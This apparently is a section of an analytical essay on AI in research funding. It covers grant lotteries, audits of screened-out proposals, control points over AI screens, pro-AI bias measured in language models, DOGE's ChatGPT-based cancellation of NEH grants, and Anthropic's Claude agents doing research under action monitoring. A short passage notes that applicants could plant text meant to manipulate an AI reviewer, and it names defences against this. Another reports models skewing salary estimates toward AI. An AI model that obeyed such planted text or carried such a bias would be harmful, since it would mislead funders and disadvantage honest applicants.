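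The Swiss National Science Foundation's method largely avoids this. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) estimates each proposal's rank and a range of plausible ranks, and only proposals whose range crosses the funding line enter a lottery. If the funder can afford 30 of 100 proposals, one ranked 12th with a range of 5 to 20 is funded outright, one ranked 35th with a range of 22 to 50 enters the lottery, and one ranked 80th with a range of 62 to 93 is rejected.

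The British Academy has run the largest British trial of partial randomisation, on its small grants for the humanities and social sciences. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners, so the gap between the two shares stayed at two points. The winners became more varied mainly because the applicants did, and the random draw itself does not seem to have corrected a bias in selection.

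*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) uses two of the Academy's other schemes as a comparison and attributes about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery. This makes much more work for the Academy's Fellows, who still have to check every application against the threshold. The Academy does not yet know how the funded research will turn out.

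The Volkswagen Foundation compared jury selection with a lottery in a programme for risky ideas. From 2017, a jury picked its best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the Foundation then drew the same number at random from all the eligible ones. *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Knoke's article for the Foundation, reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. Women's share of the awards rose from one in six to one in four. The equal publication rates are reassuring but imprecise, because if each group had 70 projects, a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. They also don't show whether either group produced anything exceptional, which was the purpose of the programme.

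In 2024, a German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching held a lottery before peer review. Each of the 5,792 eligible applicants sent in a short outline, and the foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals. Experts then chose 152 winners. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to had written a full proposal. Women received 47% of the awards, up from 38% in 2022, but the 2022 round was first come, first served, so the increase is little evidence of how the lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

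The drawback is that more than nine in ten eligible applicants never had their full idea read. Applicants split almost evenly on whether they preferred this system, and only a quarter thought it would fund better projects. Still, a random draw doesn't favor any kind of idea, whereas a model that rejects the same share of applicants may reject the same kind of idea every year.

Wang's own results count against using chance too widely. A machine learning conference publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and many rejected papers later appear elsewhere and are cited. Wang used 10,625 rejected papers to test which ones the conference should have accepted if it had 10% more places. Choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores did better than a lottery among all of them. It also did better than choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer,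 by 7.75 percentile points of later citations.

That second comparison tests the idea behind the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used such a vote since 2017. In this study, papers that a single reviewer strongly favoured did about as well as papers drawn at random. However, the study measured citations to finished papers, and a golden ticket may be meant to find work that is slow to be cited. Funders' lotteries also draw from proposals that have already passed a review, so the result doesn't show that choosing at random among proposals of similar quality gives worse results.

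### Full reviews for a random sample of rejections

An audit of this kind sends a random sample of the candidates that a screen removed to the experts who review the rest, without telling them which ones the screen removed. The funder can then estimate how many good candidates the screen missed. If a screen removes 400 proposals and the experts find that four of a sample of 80 deserved funding, that would suggest about 20 of the 400 did, although with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 50. Funders that use the same model could pool their audits to narrow the range.

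Audits would also produce review scores for some of the proposals that the "la Caixa" models reject, which currently have none. If the Foundation had audited a quarter of the 76 proposals it removed in 2025, it would have needed 57 reviews, a quarter of the 228 it saved.

Random differences between screeners can do part of the same job at no extra cost. The company in the hiring study assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a fairly lenient recruiter passed 50% more applicants than a fairly strict one. Li and colleagues found that the strict recruiters' choices were no more likely to be hired than the lenient recruiters' choices, so the strict recruiters were turning away people about as good as those they passed. A funder with an AI screen could copy this by randomly raising or lowering the cut-off for different batches of proposals.

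The best argument against audits is that they measure agreement with reviewers, not the value of the research. The "la Caixa" models learned from reviewers' scores, so if reviewers undervalue an unfamiliar method, they would confirm the models' mistake. Only funding some of the rejected work can reveal such mistakes. An American stimulus law briefly allowed something close to this when the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 165 grants that its ranking would have rejected. As Wang recounts, their citation impact per dollar did not clearly differ from that of 458 grants funded in the usual way. The 165 grants were not a random sample of rejections, so the result does not show how proposals at the bottom of the ranking would have done.

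### Money reserved for questions without data

The other remedies can only help a question that someone has already turned into a proposal. Trattner and LaRosa argue that funders should also offer small preparation grants for worthwhile questions that can't yet compete. These might pay for a first dataset, an agreed way to measure results or a partnership with an organisation that has access to the people concerned. Funders would judge applications by how much uncertainty the work would resolve, so a grant that showed a study to be impossible could still count as a success.

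AI-written applications make the proposal more urgent. When every application is well written, panels may rely more on preliminary results and track records. Trattner and LaRosa point to a plan by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon to give more weight to researchers, their teams and their past work. Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge that this could favour researchers who already have funding, and suggest ring-fenced funding as one protection. But newcomers would still need grants to build the record that such a system rewards.

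AlphaFold's effect on neglected proteins is indirect evidence that supplying data works, but AlphaFold supplied hundreds of thousands of structures at once, while a preparation grant would supply one modest dataset. No trial has tested preparation grants for this purpose.

A funder with €20 million that reserved 5% could pay for 20 preparation grants of €50,000 by giving up two ordinary awards of €500,000. Choosing the 20 would be harder. Some questions have no data because nobody has looked, and others because the answer would not matter much. A panel with little evidence may rely on applicants' reputations, which would bring back the Matthew effect in a fund meant to counter it.

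Trattner and LaRosa suggest giving people outside research a say in which questions matter, as the James Lind Alliance does when patients, carers and clinicians set priorities for health research. Funders could also combine the reserve with a lottery among preparation proposals that a panel rated about equally. They could then compare winners and losers a few years later to see whether the grants helped people submit competitive applications.

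## Who could steer technology through these systems

Funders that use bonuses, lotteries or reserved money steer research openly, but other people can steer it through settings that outsiders rarely see. Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, argues that evaluation does more than measure the quality of proposals. By choosing which projects to fund, a government speeds up some technologies at the expense of others. It therefore matters whether AI informs or determines these decisions, and who controls the AI.

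### Five points of control

| Point of control | Who holds it | Could outsiders detect a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | The funder or firm that commissions the model, or whoever writes a chatbot's instructions | Only if the holder publishes it |
| Threshold | The funder, investor or competition | Yes, if it publishes how many candidates it removes |
| Documents searched | Search platforms and data vendors | Partly, by searching for papers or companies known to exist |
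| Default ranking | Search platforms | Partly, by repeating the same searches over time |
| Choice of vendor | The funder or investor, though the AI company can update the model later | Rarely, unless the user names the model and version |

The training target matters most, and a change to it would be hard to notice. If a funder began training its model on citations in company patents instead of reviewers' scores, applicants would fill in the same form and receive the same kind of letter, but proposals in fields that rarely lead to patents would be rejected more often.

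A threshold is easier to monitor. The "la Caixa" Foundation's published figures show that its screen removed a smaller share of proposals in 2026 than in 2023, but they don't show whether the models became more lenient or the proposals improved.

When funders choose an AI vendor, they give that company influence it may not want. If many funders use the same model, an update that shifts its preferences changes all their screening at once. Switching to another company may not help much, since models from different companies largely agree on which papers to cite. A funder that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, as Thelwall and colleagues did, can at least decide when the model changes.

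Governments hold most of these controls within their own funding agencies. They can also regulate the companies and platforms that hold the others.

### Two fields and one filter

Suppose a funder receives 500 proposals from each of two fields of equal merit. Its filter removes 15% of the proposals from one field and 25% from the other, perhaps because the second field has fewer datasets. Reviewers then see 425 proposals from the first field and 375 from the second, a split of 53% to 47%.

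Suppose that each later year's 1,000 applications divide between the fields in the same proportions as the previous year's survivors. Because the filter removes the same percentages every year, each round multiplies the ratio of first-field to second-field applications by 0.85/0.75, or about 1.13. After five rounds the ratio is 1.87, and applications split 65 to 35, although the fields are still equally good.

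This result depends on applicants responding. If the mix of applications moves only a quarter of the way towards the survivors' mix each year, the split after five rounds is 54 to 46. If applicants don't respond at all, applications stay at 50 to 50 and reviewers see 53 to 47 every year.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how scientists respond to funding for particular topics. Scientists did change topics for money, but even a small change took a substantial amount. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting a scientist's topic by one standard deviation took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a shift of that size qualitatively small. A somewhat higher rejection rate would therefore lead few researchers in the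 second field to switch to the first.

A field can also shrink without anyone switching. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grant renewals were delayed. In the two years around the delay, they cut spending by over 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point, mostly by reducing total pay to employees. Laboratories with other grants cut less. Rejected applicants may also apply less often, as the Dutch researchers just below the funding line did.

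These studies suggest that a single funder's filter would produce a split closer to 54 to 46 than 65 to 35 after five years. But none of them measured how applicants respond to an AI filter, and applicants could respond faster if several funders used the same filter.

Outsiders could detect the gap in the first year if the funder published removal rates by field. With 500 proposals in each field, chance would produce a gap of 10 percentage points less than one time in 10,000. With 50 in each, chance would produce that gap about one time in five, so a small programme would need several years of data. The gap alone would not prove that the filter was unfair, because fields can differ in the quality of their proposals.

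### Accidental steering towards AI

Language models seem to favour AI when people ask them for advice. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It asked them for the five best options in investment, study, careers and start-ups, using 20 questions in five wordings each.

AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it appeared. It was in nearly every list about study or start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments. These figures don't prove a bias, because nobody knows how often AI belongs on such lists. The models were also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, and other researchers have found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

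The researchers therefore ran a second test using jobs with known salaries. From US government records, they took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched on characteristics including occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In 495 matched pairs, the researchers then swapped only the job titles. An AI title raised the models' estimates by 10.2%, whereas the AI jobs in those pairs paid 2.7% more than the other jobs.

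In a third test, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes had awarded. They overestimated the totals for AI programmes by 28% more than those for other computing programmes, with a wide plausible range of 13% to 46%. All 11 models were biased in the same direction in both tests that had known answers.

The researchers gave the models no search tools and disabled or minimised their step-by-step reasoning where they could, so a model with both might do better. They also tested the models on salaries and degrees, not proposals. But a funder or investor could run a similar test on its own screening system by comparing the scores for one project described with and without the language of AI. If the scores differed as much as the salaries did, the bias would mainly affect projects near the threshold. A venture capital firm that sees 1,000 leads a week would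 have many of those.

Applicants can add to the effect by writing for a machine reader. Laurito and colleagues (2025), cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, found that language models favour text that language models wrote. An applicant who drafts a proposal with a chatbot may therefore have an advantage when another chatbot screens it. If everyone does this, the advantage disappears and the proposals become harder to tell apart.

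Rewording a proposal doesn't change what anyone studies, but adding an AI component that the question doesn't need does.

An applicant could also put text in a proposal that is meant to manipulate an AI reviewer instead of informing it. This would favor dishonest applicants more than any particular field. Funders can reduce the risk by checking submissions for such text and having a person read any proposal whose score doesn't seem to match its content.

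### A government that used ChatGPT to choose grants to cancel

In 2025, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, used ChatGPT to review awards from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American public funder. The administration opposed programmes on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to a court ruling quoted by Techdirt (2026), DOGE gave ChatGPT a short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked whether the project related "at all" to DEI, yes or no. A staff member then copied ChatGPT's reasons into the final lists, which also drew on recommendations from NEH staff.

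ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants (91%), and 42 survived, according to Fortune (2026). The flagged grants included a study of literary agents and the publishing industry, and an AI ethics centre.

That question set both the topic to flag and how strong a grant's connection to it had to be. DOGE could have asked whether DEI was a project's main purpose, which would probably have flagged far fewer grants. Officials chose the question and acted on the answers, so the policy did not come from the model. DOGE could have searched for keywords instead, but ChatGPT also gave a written reason for each grant, which could make crude sorting look like an assessment.

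In May 2026, US District Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. PBS reports that she found they violated the First Amendment right to free speech and the right to equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. The ruling covered more than 1,400 grants, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", so officials could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

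Outsiders learned how the screening worked because scholarly societies sued. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) published emails and testimony from the case, including sworn interviews held in January 2026, about ten months after the screening. A rejected applicant has less to sue over than someone whose grant the government cancelled, and so would find it harder to get such evidence. The First Amendment also restrains only governments, not private foundations or venture capital firms.

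Other American agencies have steered research in different ways. Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, reports that the Transportation Department uses AI to look for links between research applicants and foreign adversaries. This screening is meant to protect security, but it could also disadvantage fields where international collaboration is common. Officials can also steer research without AI. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes federal records showing that DOGE initiated cuts across the foundation and that the White House also chose awards to cancel.

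### Protective technologies first

Someone could use the same controls to make technology safer. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose that funders and governments consider the order in which technologies arrive. They might delay those that increase a risk and speed up those that reduce it. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four categories, which climate change can illustrate:

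- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe, as coal power does.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, such as equipment that captures a power station's carbon.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, such as sea walls.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, such as solar power.

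In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, a later version of the paper, Sandbrink et al. (2024) cite low-emission technologies as proof that managing the timing of technologies can work, and suggest doing the same for synthetic biology and AI. This requires someone to predict a technology's effects and be able to change when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

AI systems could help with both the prediction and the selection. A funder could add points to proposals that a model classes as protective. It could also use a model to search published papers for neglected protective uses and then contact the scientists, as Northwestern's staff do for commercial uses. The search would disadvantage other applicants less, because it would affect them only if the contacted scientists competed for the same money.

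The best argument for steering technology through these systems is that they already favour some technologies. A score trained on renewed patents favours work that firms expect to profit from, so it may undervalue protection against a rare disaster, which may have few customers until the disaster happens. A funder that adopts such a score without correcting it is still steering technology towards profitable work.

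Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can agree on what counts as protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced differential technological development in 2002, listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because they could reduce other risks. Many people now consider both dangerous. Nielsen accepts that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft, but the idea is meant to guide long-term choices, which are the hardest to classify.

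Nielsen also objects that the approach assumes more technology will fix the problems technology causes, which shifts power towards technical experts. If one funder's model did the classifying, that power would be even more concentrated, because whoever wrote the definition of "protective" would be deciding for every applicant. A later official could also replace that definition with one as crude as DOGE's question.

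Errors would also be common because protective work is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are protective, and a model correctly labels 90% of them but wrongly labels 10% of the others as protective. The extra points would go to 45 protective proposals and 95 others, so about two-thirds of them would go to the wrong projects.

Nielsen recommends regular reassessment and independent judgments from varied sources. A funder could follow this advice by publishing its definition, having people check each label, and limiting the bonus to a small part of its budget. Several funders with different definitions would also be safer than one, since a mistake by any one of them would affect fewer projects.

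Nielsen wrote in January 2024 that a growing number of funding decisions aimed to support such technologies, and worried that poor definitions could make those decisions harmful. Using an AI score to make these decisions would go a step further.

### AI agents that choose research directions

AI can influence research more directly by doing it. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

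Leading a project is different from deciding that it is worth doing. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude still fell well short of people at choosing goals. The company described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

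Claude is improving at smaller choices of direction. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then judged which choice was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64%. This shows progress between models, but not that Claude chooses better than people in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly.

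Small choices by many agents could still add up. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If they shared a slight preference for familiar methods, it would affect thousands of experiments before anyone reviewed the overall direction. Such a preference is plausible, because the research ideas that Tang and Yang collected from language models were less varied than human papers. Anthropic screens every action the agents take, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion that month. But a screen for unsafe actions would not catch thousands of acceptable experiments that all favored familiar methods.

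Anthropic also reported that safety work received 6% of its computing power for AI research during one week in July, and 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out. These are low estimates, because Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. The higher share for AI-run research doesn't show that Claude prefers safety, since people may have given it more of those projects. If companies published such figures regularly, outsiders could see whether safety research was keeping up with capability research.

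Checking them is harder. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help competitors. METR could say what kind of evidence was missing, but readers can't judge that evidence for themselves.

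### The size of the lever

A single funder's screen has a small effect compared with a government's budget. The "la Caixa" models probably made the programme miss about one deserving winner a year out of 34. In July 2026, the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science. Kovac (2026), who reports the pledge in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, adds that the White House's senior science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The White House also wants to move billions of dollars from peer-reviewed funding to individual scientists and AI (Collins 2026, *White House wants to shift billions of dollars of research funding*).

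A filter has more influence when it controls a larger budget. If the filter in the two-field example screened proposals for a $5 billion budget, and reviewers funded the surviving proposals in proportion, raising the favoured field's share of those proposals from 50% to 53% would give it about $150 million more. A funder could make that change by adjusting a model, without the debate that a transfer of that size would receive in a legislature.

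A start-up that one investor's screening software rejects can look for money elsewhere, so a screen could delay the company but would rarely stop the technology. Bostrom argued more generally that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential.

Regulation can have a larger effect than either. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018, the US government pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions continued in 2024. Nielsen also thinks public opposition may have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by raising their costs, without a formal ban.

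When researchers change direction after winning a grant, they weaken any attempt to steer technology by selecting proposals. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* reports a study, based on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, which found that such changes were common between winning a grant and publishing the results. A funder that selects a proposal for its topic may therefore pay for work on a different topic.

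AI screens probably have the most influence over early research that no company would pay for, in fields with few funders, especially if those funders use the same model.
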